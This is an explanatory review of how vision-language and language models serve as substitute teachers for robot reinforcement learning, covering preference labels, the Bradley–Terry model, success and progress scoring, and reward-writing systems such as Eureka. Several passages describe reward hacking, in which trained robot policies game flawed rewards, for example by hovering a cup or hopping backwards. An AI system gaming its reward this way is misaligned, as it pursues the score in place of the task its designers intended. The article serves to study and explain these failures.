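# Vision-language models as substitute teachers for robot reward and preference learning

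## How robots learn from a teacher's judgments

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a reward (a number that measures how well it did) and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but a robot in a kitchen has no score, so it needs a teacher, someone or something that judges what it did. For a long time the teacher was an engineer who wrote a formula for the reward or a person who watched the robot. Since about 2023 researchers have increasingly used vision-language models (VLMs) as the teacher. These AI models take images or video together with text and answer in text. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classifies 114 methods that use large pretrained models to help judge robot behaviour.

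### Rewards, policies and rollouts

Take a robot arm that has to put a cup on a plate. Many times a second it reads its cameras and joint sensors and makes a small movement. The rule that turns those readings into the next movement is the policy, usually a neural network. One recorded attempt at the task is a rollout, or trajectory. At each step t the robot receives a reward r_t, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

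return = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …

The discount factor γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the only reward is a 1 when the cup stands on the plate, and γ is 0.99. Success at step 50 is worth 0.61 and success at step 100 is worth 0.37, so training favours the quicker policy.

That all-or-nothing reward is easy to write but nearly useless for training a policy from scratch. An untrained policy almost never sets a cup on a plate, so nearly every rollout earns zero, even a near miss. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) found this problem in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, where a simulated arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when they rewarded only the finished stack. When they added partial rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for lifting it,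 the arm learned to grasp the brick but not to stack it. It learned the whole task only after they added terms that rose smoothly as the gripper neared the brick and the brick neared its place. The success-only reward did work when they started the arm at points along successful attempts, but that requires a demonstrator or a controller that can already do the task.

Rewarding partial progress can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high reward in a way the designer never intended. In one version of a brick-stacking reward, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. In another, the arm flipped the brick because the formula measured the brick's position from the wrong point. Similarly, a reward based only on the distance between a cup and a plate would be just as high if the cup were lying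 on its side.

The rewards in published benchmarks can also give high scores to bad behavior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated care robot that scored well on its benchmark's reward for scratching a patient's itch. At one point, the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. On a humanoid benchmark, one simple script earned a high reward for walking by hopping backwards, and another earned a high reward for crawling by rocking in place.

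Engineers mostly find such faults by watching the robot misbehave, and then change the formula. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors agreed to describe how they designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they wrote a formula and then adjusted it by hand until the policy looked satisfactory. The formula also needs measurements, such as the position of the cup. A simulator provides the exact position, but measuring it in a real kitchen requires extra cameras or markers.

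### Learning a reward from comparisons

A person can see at a glance whether the cup is on the plate, and some current systems rely on exactly that. In *RL Token* (2026), a human supervisor marks the end of each attempt as a success or a failure, and the robot receives 1 or 0. This is still a thin signal, and it takes a person's attention for every attempt. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone can afford to have people judge. They asked people about a small sample and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rest. The procedure, preference-based reinforcement learning, runs in a loop:

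1. The robot produces a batch of rollouts with its current policy.
2. A program cuts short clips from them and shows the teacher two at a time.
3. The teacher marks which clip is better, or that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible. These answers are the preference labels.
4. The program fits the reward model, so that clips the teacher preferred get higher total rewards.
5. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise the reward model's output, and the new policy produces the next batch.

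The clips in the 2017 experiments lasted one to two seconds, and the hired labellers took three to five seconds to judge each pair. On simulated robotics tasks, robots trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a formula, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time.

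A score out of ten would carry more information than a bare preference, but Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores. Asking for new comparisons throughout training matters too. When they collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy exploited what it missed. In the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless identical rallies.

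Step 4 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Most of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. Add up the rewards that the reward model gives to each moment of clip A and call the total R_A; do the same for clip B. The predicted chance that the teacher prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

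Suppose the gripper closes on the cup in clip A, for a total reward of 2, and stops short in clip B, for a total of 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the chance that the teacher picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. This chance depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 12 and 11 also give 73%. Equal totals give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Chess ratings are used in much the same way, to predict who will win from the difference between two players' ratings.

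Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the teacher's choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. In the cup example, the penalty is 0.31 if the teacher chose A and 1.31 if the teacher chose B, so a surprising label changes the rewards more than an expected one. People sometimes press the wrong key even when the better option is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which keeps any predicted probability at or below 95%.

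The formula assumes that people judge a clip by its summed reward, with every moment counting equally. *SP3O* (2026) recounts the main objection that two clips can have the same total, but a person may still prefer one because of how it ends, for example with the cup upright above the plate rather than slipping. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) replaced the plain sum with a weighted one and let the reward at each moment depend on what had come before. On four simulated maze datasets with labels from real people, robots that learned from this model scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for the standard reward model and 59 for training on the true reward. The plain sum is still the usual choice.

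### People, scripts and AI models as teachers

The loop works the same way whoever supplies the labels. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible labelers: a human expert, a scripted teacher and a VLM.

A scripted teacher is a program that looks up the simulator's true reward for two clips and picks the one with the higher total. It answers instantly and costs nothing, and the experimenter can grade the finished robot against the same reward. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on "human" preferences uses a scripted teacher because real people cost too much.

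Such a teacher is unrealistically accurate, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced deliberately flawed versions. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another discounts earlier moments by a factor of 0.9 per step, so something ten steps before the end of a clip counts about a third as much as the end. Others skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good, or declare close pairs a tie. Another chooses at random with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so it would pick the better of the two cup clips only 73% of the time. Two leading algorithms at the time did fairly well with teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did badly with teachers that gave wrong labels.

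Human teachers also differ from scripted ones in ways that random error does not capture. Kim and colleagues found that the two disagreed at high rates on every task tested. In the maze, for instance, people considered the robot's heading, which the script ignored. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most human labellers chose the clip with the lower true reward, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or roundabout to a viewer.

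Replacing scripted labels with human ones can make the finished robot perform worse or better. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the same method averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones, a small loss, but on one walking dataset its score fell from 108 to 91. In the 2017 experiments, human labels beat scripted ones on a four-legged walking task, apparently because the labellers were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Experiments with a scripted teacher are therefore a fair test of a learning algorithm but weak evidence of what people want. Similarly, when researchers grade a VLM's labels against a simulator's reward, a high score means that the VLM agrees with the script, not necessarily with people.

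A VLM needs no access to the true reward. It receives a description of the task and images from two clips, and returns a label. It costs less than a person but is slower and more expensive than a script. Wu and colleagues report that VLMs often abstain when two clips look alike, which wastes the query. This is worse early in training, when the robot moves aimlessly and any teacher would see little difference between clips.

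### Three jobs a model can take over

Labelling comparisons is the job closest to the human teacher's original one. The model sees two attempts with the cup and picks the better one, and the rest of the loop described above stays the same. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that comparisons are often easier to obtain than well-calibrated scores, but that an ordering must be converted into numbers before the robot has anything to maximise.

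A model can also judge a single rollout. A success verdict is a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether the cup is on the plate. A progress score measures how far the attempt, or a moment in it, has got towards finishing the task. Progress is harder to judge because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the same image can stand for different amounts of progress, depending on the task and on what happened earlier. A picture of the gripper holding the cup just above the plate could come from a robot about to put the cup down or from one that has just picked it up again. Unlike a success verdict, a progress score can distinguish an attempt that nearly worked from one that made no progress.

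The remaining job is to write the reward as computer code. A language model reads the task description, and often the simulator's source code, and writes a formula that gives points for each step, such as moving the gripper towards the cup, lifting the cup, and bringing it over the plate. The robot trains on that formula, and the model revises it based on the results. The model replaces the engineer who would otherwise write the reward, but the code still can only use quantities that the robot or simulator can measure.

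### Measuring how good a teacher is

The natural measure for comparisons is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which a model and a person choose the same rollout. Guessing between two options gives 50%. Excluding abstentions can inflate the rate. For example, a model that declines to judge 40 of 100 pairs and matches the person on 48 of the other 60 has an agreement rate of 80% on the pairs it answered but 48% on all of them. A rate of 100% is an unreasonable target because people disagree with each other. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that when two of its researchers rated the same robot videos, their scores correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed the task and at 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally.

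Plain accuracy is a misleading measure of success verdicts when successes and failures are unequal in number. Suppose that 80 of 100 attempts with the cup succeed and 20 fail. A judge that always answers "success" scores 80%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on true successes (here 100%) and the accuracy on true failures (here 0%), so it gives this judge 50%, the same as guessing. A judge that recognises 64 of the 80 successes and 15 of the 20 failures has a slightly lower plain accuracy, 79%, but a much higher balanced accuracy, 77.5%. The five failures it misses are false positives, which are bad rollouts that the teacher judges good. These are the dangerous errors for a robot in training, because the policy is rewarded for repeating the bad behaviour.

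The common measure for progress scores is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and true scores. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses it on a scale from 1 to 5. If the true scores of three rollouts are 5, 2 and 3 and the model answers 4, 2 and 5, the errors are 1, 0 and 2 and the MAE is 1. Lower is better, but the MAE does not show how the errors are distributed. On five rollouts with true scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a model that always answers 3 has an MAE of only 1.2, even though it cannot tell the rollouts apart.

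### Four views of the substitute teacher

Researchers disagree about how far a model can replace the person in this arrangement.

- A general model suffices: Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, trained simulated robots on the preferences of off-the-shelf VLMs that had only a text description of the goal and pairs of images.
- The model must be trained on robot data, because, as Lee and colleagues argue in *RoboReward*, general skill with images and language does not guarantee the precision that reinforcement learning needs.
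- People must keep the doubtful cases, with the model labelling the clear ones and passing on those where it is likely to be wrong.
- Current models reward what people would reject: Liang and colleagues cite real-robot tests by Tian and colleagues in which learned reward models gave too much reward to unsafe or only superficially task-like behaviour that human evaluators turned down.

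## The case for general models as teachers: comparing and scoring robot behaviour

Researchers who think a general model suffices point out that someone who has never worked with robots can tell an open drawer from a shut one. A VLM that has learned from huge collections of pictures and text may be able to do the same. If so, a new task requires only a new sentence describing it, and nobody has to write a formula, give demonstrations or label rollouts. Wang and colleagues add that users can swap in a better VLM when one comes out and keep the rest of the method.

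### Scoring a picture by its likeness to a sentence

Early versions of this idea used CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI that matches pictures with captions. CLIP does not answer in text, so it is a simpler kind of model than the VLMs that came later. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, a vector, and another turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training makes the vectors of a picture and its own caption point in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this match directly as the reward:

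reward = (image vector · text vector) / (length of image vector × length of text vector)

The result is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" has the vector (3, 4). An image with the vector (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and an image with the vector (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.60, so the robot gets a higher score by moving towards the first pose. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of numbers or more.

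Rocamonde and colleagues tested eight postures on a simulated humanoid, after adjusting its colours and the camera to suit CLIP. One researcher watched 100 rollouts per task and counted a success when the robot held the posture for at least half of the rollout. The robot scored 100% on kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It scored 64% on putting its hands on its hips and 0% on both crossing its arms and standing on one leg. The researchers suspected that CLIP could not tell hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet might make balancing on one leg impossible.

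For their most cited result, they trained the robot to kneel with four CLIP models, and the three smaller ones gave 0% success while the largest gave 100%. Success jumped suddenly even though the rewards had come steadily closer to human labels as the models grew. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) add in *VLM-RM*, a summary of the same work, that some apparent reward hacking with small CLIP models disappeared with bigger ones. They expected larger models to remove most of the remaining failures. The paper warns that one sentence may leave out part of what a person wants, and that this risk grows as tasks become more complex.

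*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) used off-the-shelf CLIP as the reward for a single agent with thousands of language goals. In robot manipulation, however, CLIP rewards are now mainly a baseline for newer methods. Wang and colleagues found that agents trained on CLIP rewards solved only the easiest of seven tasks, balancing a pole on a cart.

### Comparing two images: RL-VLM-F

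Wang and colleagues kept the loop that Christiano and colleagues had used with people and gave the labeller's part to a VLM. They used Gemini-Pro for six tasks and GPT-4V for the seventh, cloth folding, where Gemini-Pro did poorly. One round works as follows:

1. The robot acts with its current policy, and a program stores the camera images.
2. The program picks two stored images at random and sends them to the VLM with a sentence describing the goal.
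3. The VLM writes a free-text analysis of how well each image achieves the goal.
4. A second query repeats that analysis and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, −1 if there is no discernible difference.
5. The program discards the pairs marked −1 and fits the reward model to the rest with the Bradley–Terry formula. Each "clip" is a single image, so there is nothing to add up.
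6. The program recomputes the reward of every past moment in its memory with the new reward model, and training continues.

The relabelling in step 6 matters because the robot learns from old experience as well as new. Without it, experience from the first hour would keep the rewards assigned by a model that had seen hardly any labels. The separate analysis in step 3 also helps. When Wang and colleagues skipped it and asked for the label straight away, the robot did worse on three of the four tasks they checked.

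The method rests on three assumptions. The VLM's training must be broad enough to carry over to unfamiliar scenes and tasks. The VLM must be able to compare several images at once. And the quality of the robot's work must be visible in an image or a sequence of images, which excludes tasks that depend on things such as how hard the gripper squeezes.

All seven tasks ran in simulation. Besides the pole on the cart, a robot arm had to open a drawer, push a football into a goal and sweep a cube into a hole. The other three involved soft materials or liquid: folding a cloth diagonally, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling. Wang and colleagues used the same prompt for every task, changing only the goal sentence. For the three robot-arm tasks, they made the arm invisible in the images so that the VLM would focus on the object.

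RL-VLM-F beat every other reward method tested on all seven tasks. These included CLIP, a similar matching model called BLIP-2, and a version in which the same VLM scored single images from 0 to 1. RL-VLM-F also matched or beat a scripted teacher on every task except cloth folding. It beat the scripted teacher on the sweeping task, probably because the benchmark's reward gives points for grasping the cube, even though a robot can push it into the hole without grasping it. The VLM's only instruction was to "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole".

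### Why a comparison can be easier than a score

Wang and colleagues argue that raw scores from a VLM are noisy and inconsistent. Scores need a fixed scale. If the VLM gives a half-open drawer 0.3 in one query and 0.6 in the next, the reward model has to fit both numbers. When comparing two images, the VLM only has to pick the one where the drawer is further open. On the drawer task, the reward learned from scores also stayed at zero throughout a successful rollout, probably because the VLM had given most training images a 0 and the reward model had learned to predict 0 everywhere. Comparing a shut drawer with one open a crack would still have produced a useful label.

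Gemini-Pro is a 2023 model, but later work has found similar results. In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) reran both approaches with Gemini 2.0 Flash and about 5,000 labels per task on seven tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop jobs for a robot arm. Robots that learned from image comparisons succeeded 57% of the time on average, compared with 37% for robots that learned from ratings of single images. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) cite a 2025 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues, in which reward models trained on AI preferences worked better than scores taken directly from a language model.

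The comparisons need not be very accurate. Wang and colleagues checked their labels against the simulator and sorted the pairs by how much the two images differed in progress. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones on every task, and most errors and abstentions came from pairs that were nearly alike. The Bradley–Terry formula shows why such labels can still be useful. If the teacher picks the better of two images 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward difference between them is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so the better image still gets the higher reward. At 75% the difference is 1.10, and below 50% it is negative.

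This argument holds only if the VLM's errors are scattered. If a VLM nearly always misjudges one kind of image, more labels will reinforce the mistake. Even in the successful runs, the learned reward was bumpy, with many false peaks on the way to the goal.

### From single images to text and video

*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares whole stretches of movement, because a single image does not show which way the arm is moving. Its method, RL-SaLLM-F, converts each rollout to text, mainly a list of positions, and asks GPT-4o-mini which rollout is better.

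Replacing the scripted teacher with the model did not work. Its labels matched the script's 58.2% of the time, and the robot learned little. Tu and colleagues attribute this to "query ambiguity", which arises because both rollouts are usually failures early in training. In one pair from a button-pressing task, the arm drifted upwards in one rollout and back to the left in the other. The script can still rank the two, but a person or a language model has no clear basis for preferring either.

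The remedy is to have the language model write a better rollout. The model receives the better of the two real rollouts and writes an imagined list of positions that starts at the same place and gets closer to the goal. A program checks the format and adds the new pair to the training data, with the imagined rollout marked as the better one. The imagined movement can be physically impossible, because it only serves as an example of progress for the reward model and no robot has to copy it.

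With this addition and a check that repeats each question in reverse order, the share of labels that matched the script rose to 72.3%. Some of the rise came from the policy improving, which made its rollouts easier to tell apart. On several Meta-World tasks, the trained robots did as well as or better than robots trained with a scripted teacher. The method requires someone to measure the positions, however, and Wang and colleagues had chosen images partly because the state of a cloth is hard to describe in words.

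Ni and colleagues returned to visual input but compared short videos. Their VLM receives frames from two clips, a task description, and images of the starting scene and the goal, which give it more information than a sentence would. It also rates how complete the task is in each frame. The reward model uses those ratings as a rough guide to which moments made the preferred clip better.

In their tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash across ten tasks, video comparisons gave 51.5% correct labels, 15.0% wrong labels and 33.5% abstentions. Image comparisons gave 41.6% correct labels, 15.6% wrong labels and 42.8% abstentions. On the pairs the VLM answered, accuracy was only slightly higher with video (77%) than with images (73%), so video's main benefit was fewer abstentions. Wu and colleagues tackle abstentions by choosing more carefully which pairs to send to the VLM.

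CoRe adds the reward it learns from comparisons to a formula that GPT-4.1 mini writes as code. It picks the candidate formula that agrees best with the VLM's labels. Selecting formulas by task completion had favoured a robot that drove in a nail with the handle of the hammer. The results below, from July 2026, show how much each part contributes.

| Source of the reward | Average success on seven Meta-World tasks |
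|---|---|
| Benchmark's detailed hand-written reward | 99% |
| CoRe: code plus video comparisons | 99% |
| CoRe's code alone | 83% |
| Benchmark's success-only reward | 70% |
| CoRe's video comparisons alone | 59% |
| Image comparisons (RL-VLM-F) | 57% |
| CLIP similarity | 5% |

Ni and colleagues say CoRe reaches human-level performance, but "human-level" here refers to the reward that engineers wrote for the benchmark (top row), and no people judged these robots. Full CoRe used about 500 labels per task, a tenth as many as RL-VLM-F, and the average training run cost $0.37 in model fees, compared with $0.79. However, video comparisons alone barely beat image comparisons, and both did worse than a plain success signal. A robot trained only on video comparisons pressed a button in just 9% of attempts. Most of CoRe's advantage on these tasks therefore comes from combining comparisons with code,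 although comparisons did better than code on cloth, rope and water.

The CoRe policies also worked when moved from the simulator to a real robot arm with no further training. They opened a drawer in 90% of 20 attempts, turned a dial in 70% and hammered a nail in 80%. The RL-VLM-F policies succeeded in 65%, 45% and 35%, respectively.

Comparisons can also rank finished policies. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), a VLM writes a structured description of each of two robot videos, then picks the better video.

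### Using comparisons without trusting them

The case for general models would be stronger if a cheap, error-prone VLM could do no lasting harm. Müller and Kudenko get close to this by using the VLM's comparisons only as hints. Their robot already receives a true reward of 1 at each step when the object is in its goal position. The VLM compares pairs of images, as in RL-VLM-F, but the program turns the resulting reward model into a potential Φ, an estimate of how promising each state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the robot receives this bonus on top of the true reward:

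bonus = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a rollout, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel out. Suppose the potentials are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, followed by a final state whose potential the method sets to 0, and let γ be 1 for simplicity. The bonuses are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4, which add up to −0.2, minus the potential of the starting state. Any other route from the same start gives the same total, so a bad potential cannot change which policy is best, though it can lead the robot to explore in the wrong direction.

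That allowed Müller and Kudenko to use small open models whose labels were often wrong. Ovis2, with 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), labelled 59% of image pairs correctly on a button-pressing task and about 48% on opening a drawer or a door, which is no better than guessing. Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, labelled 60% to 75% correctly on three kitchen tasks. Adding the learned reward directly to the true one, as RL-VLM-F would, hindered learning on three of the five tasks in their main comparison, while the potential-based version sped up learning on all five. On the button task, learning was faster with the potential-based version than with the benchmark's hand-written reward.

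A further test replaced the VLM with a program designed to give wrong labels. The robot still learned to open the door when every label was wrong, though more slowly at first. Clear gains began when 60% of the labels were correct.

However, the guarantee depends on the true reward, so a person or another system still has to recognise success. The VLM here assists that other teacher.

### Asking whether the robot succeeded

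The obvious way to fill that gap is to show a VLM the video, state the task and ask whether the robot completed it. Early versions of this method, such as one by Du and colleagues (2023) that Rocamonde and colleagues mention, needed fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on examples of this kind of judgement. Current general models can be used without any robot-specific training, but they often report success when the robot has not completed the task.

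Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, asked a VLM directly whether rollouts had succeeded on six simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Only 33% of the rollouts it called successes had succeeded. Asking it to reason step by step before answering raised this to 44%.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) show in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* that such false positives can make training fail. They used Qwen3-VL, a newer open model from 2025, as the only source of reward for a robot that had to pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg. The VLM often marked the task as complete when the robot had only picked up the nut. The rewards rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

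### Asking how far the robot has got

Ma and colleagues proposed Generative Value Learning (GVL), a way to get progress scores from a general model. GVL shuffles 30 frames from a rollout and prompts the VLM to give each one a completion percentage. Putting the frames back in order then turns the percentages into a progress curve.

When Ma and colleagues supplied the frames in their original order, Gemini-1.5-Pro tended to produce steadily rising percentages whatever the robot did. A robot that dropped the cup halfway would get much the same curve as one that put it on the plate. Shuffling the frames means that a frame's position gives no clue to its percentage, so the VLM has to base its estimate on what the picture shows.

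The first frame stays in its place, and the VLM is told that it came first, because a video of a drawer opening looks like a drawer closing when played backwards. The VLM also gives all its percentages in one answer, so it can take the earlier ones into account when choosing each new one. When Ma and colleagues asked about each frame separately, the scores had a correlation of −0.08 with the true order on one dataset, compared with 0.74 for the full method.

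The same idea can be used to judge whether a rollout succeeded. The percentages should roughly restore the frames' original order in a successful rollout, but they usually do not in a failed one, which contains repeated attempts and near-identical frames. On the two-armed tasks, counting a rollout as a success when the two orders matched closely enough was 71% accurate, compared with 62% for asking the model directly whether the rollout succeeded. Of the rollouts this method counted as successes, 71% were real successes, and adding one worked example to the prompt raised that share to 85%.

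Ma and colleagues also used the percentages to decide which parts of human demonstrations a real robot should imitate most closely. Tested ten times on each task, the robot did better on four of the seven tasks, the same on one and worse on two. For those last two, the overhead camera did not show progress clearly.

GVL did much worse with open models than with Gemini. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, argue that the weakness lies in writing numbers rather than in understanding video. Their method asks for no number. The prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether this is true, and the program reads off the probability that the VLM assigns to the word "True" as its next word. The score for the video up to time t is

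r_t = log P("True" given the video up to t and the instruction)

The program repeats this for longer and longer stretches of the video. The score tends to rise in a successful rollout. Shuffling is unnecessary because each question concerns a single stretch.

On 497 successful real-robot rollouts, this score had a mean absolute error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 with Qwen3-VL-8B. GVL with the same model had an error of 0.39, and Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data, had 0.16. This is the best published support for the claim that robot-specific training is unnecessary, but the test favoured the method by using only successful rollouts. The method stretches each rollout's scores to run from 0 to 1, which would hide the difference between a success and a failure.

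Chen and colleagues therefore ran two other checks, both on unstretched scores. Pairing videos with instructions for a different task cut the average score from −1.68 to −5.04, meaning the typical probability of "True" fell from about 19% to 0.6%. They also tested 150 successes and 129 failures with a score that combined several such probabilities. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B ranked a random success above a random failure 96.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Robometer.

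They then used the scores to weight demonstrations for a real robot arm on six tasks. The arm earned more partial credit on every task than it did with ordinary imitation, going from 7 to 10 out of 10 for placing a doll in a box, but only from 2 to 3 for placing a toy car. With ten attempts per task, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Improving the question with demonstrations

Gumbsch and colleagues went back to the yes-or-no question and looked for a better way to phrase it. Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and rewrites the task instruction with the help of 3 to 10 demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. The program cuts each demonstration into clips that all begin at the start and end at successive moments, so most clips show an unfinished task. A second VLM receives the current instruction and some of the mistakes it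 led to, and proposes a new version. The program keeps the new version if it scores higher on

score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The weight is small because false positives do damage. But it also means a search can get stuck on an instruction that rejects everything, since that instruction scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The program therefore runs several searches of 100 steps from different starting points and keeps the best result.

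On a can-moving task, the original instruction accepted every finished clip but also 26% of the unfinished ones. The new instruction accepted 69% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones. Balanced accuracy fell from 87% to 84%, yet the robot trained with the new instruction learned the task much better. This is consistent with false positives doing more harm than false negatives.

The new instructions typically specify what counts as success (for example, a mug must be fully under the coffee machine) and which small misalignments to ignore. Some are strange, such as one that describes a blue stick as red, apparently because of how it looks in the gripper, but still leads to better verdicts.

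On four Meta-World tasks, the rewritten instructions raised success by up to 40% and beat every other VLM-based reward in the test, including GVL with Qwen3-VL-32B. In three training runs on a single real-robot task, putting a lid on a pot, training with the VLM's verdicts worked about as well as training with true success signals. But the teacher no longer works from a description alone, since a person has to provide and label the demonstrations.

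### Larger and newer models

The forecast that better models will make better teachers has been only partly tested. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-VL-32B was better than the 8-billion-parameter version at separating successes from failures but worse at scoring progress, with an error of 0.19 compared with 0.13. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much stronger general model, did worse than either. Chen and colleagues suspect that the chat format imposed by Google's interface was responsible, since similar formatting also hurt the open models. GVL remained the better method with Gemini-2.5-Pro.

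The teachers in all these experiments are models from early 2026 or before, well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Some newer systems use general models to control robots directly. *MotorMind* (2026) does so with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and no training on the task. Its designers chose that model partly for speed, and they still consider VLMs not fully reliable at judging progress or completion, so the system checks its progress repeatedly and verifies the outcome of each step.

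## Language models that write reward code

A language model can also write the reward formula in place of an engineer. It writes the formula as a program, usually in Python, that calculates the reward at every step of training. Nobody has to query the model again until the formula needs revising. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot-learning techniques, points out that the end product is still a trained policy, so the finished robot runs without the language model.

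### A reward program for the cup

For the robot that has to put a cup on a plate, a language model might write something like this invented example:

```python
def reward(gripper, cup, plate):               # positions in metres
    reach = -distance(gripper, cup)            # move the gripper to the cup
    lift  = 1.0 if cup.height > 0.10 else 0.0  # pick the cup up
    carry = -distance(cup, plate)              # bring the cup to the plate
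    done  = 10.0 if distance(cup, plate) < 0.02 else 0.0
    return reach + lift + carry + done
```

Suppose an attempt ends as soon as the cup reaches the plate. The `lift` term gives 1 point for every step the cup spends in the air. A robot that holds the cup just over 10 centimetres above the plate gets about 0.9 points a step. After 12 steps it has more than the 10 points it would get for finishing, so the highest-scoring policy is to hover for as long as possible. Giving the lift bonus only once would fix this. The program also ignores whether the cup is upright, as does the distance-only reward described earlier.

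### How Eureka writes and revises rewards

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the cycle of writing a reward, watching what the robot learns and changing the formula. Their system used GPT-4 and worked as follows:

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that lists quantities such as joint angles and object positions. It leaves out any existing reward.
2. GPT-4 receives this code and a short task description, and writes 16 reward programs. Some crash, but on every task at least one of the first 16 ran.
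3. The simulator trains a new policy with each working program.
4. A fitness function scores the policies. This is the benchmark's own measure of performance, such as a running robot's speed or whether the robot completed the task.
5. Another script writes a "reward reflection" on the best program, listing the value of each term and the fitness score at several points in training.
6. GPT-4 receives the best program and its reflection and writes 16 new versions. It can change a number, reshape a term or add a new one.

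The search runs for five rounds. Ma, Liang and colleagues ran it five times per task, producing up to 400 reward programs for each.

In the cup example, the reflection would show `lift` near its maximum and `done` near zero, which would point GPT-4 to the faulty line. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, the average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

The many training runs require the most computation. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes that Eureka-style methods need many full training runs, while its own method for adapting a robot's behaviour needs a single trial after each query. Eureka kept training time manageable by running many simulations in parallel on GPUs.

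### Filling in a template or writing freely

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave GPT-4 less freedom. People wrote the reward terms in advance, and GPT-4 chose the numbers in them. One term, for example, can control how high a four-legged robot holds its body:

reward = −w · |h − ψ|

Here h is the body's height, and GPT-4 sets the target height ψ and the term's weight w. It first expands the user's instruction into a fuller description of the movement, then turns that description into settings. Without the first step, the reward for opening a drawer often lacked the term that brings the hand to the handle.

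This system uses a planner instead of training a policy. The planner simulates possible movements a short way ahead, picks the sequence with the highest reward, carries out the first action and plans again. A person can watch the result at once and correct it. With four instructions, for example, a user got the simulated robot to stand up and moonwalk. The system handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a version in which GPT-4 combined ready-made skills. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues did not compare its rewards with expert-written ones.

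Like Eureka, *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write the whole reward program, but it gives GPT-4 a compact description of the robot and objects instead of the simulator's code. GPT-4 writes one program at a time, and a person can comment on the trained robot before the next version. Free-form code can divide a task into stages with "if" statements, or describe a chair by many points on its surface. The Language to Rewards template could not handle a chair described this way.

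### Comparisons with expert-written rewards

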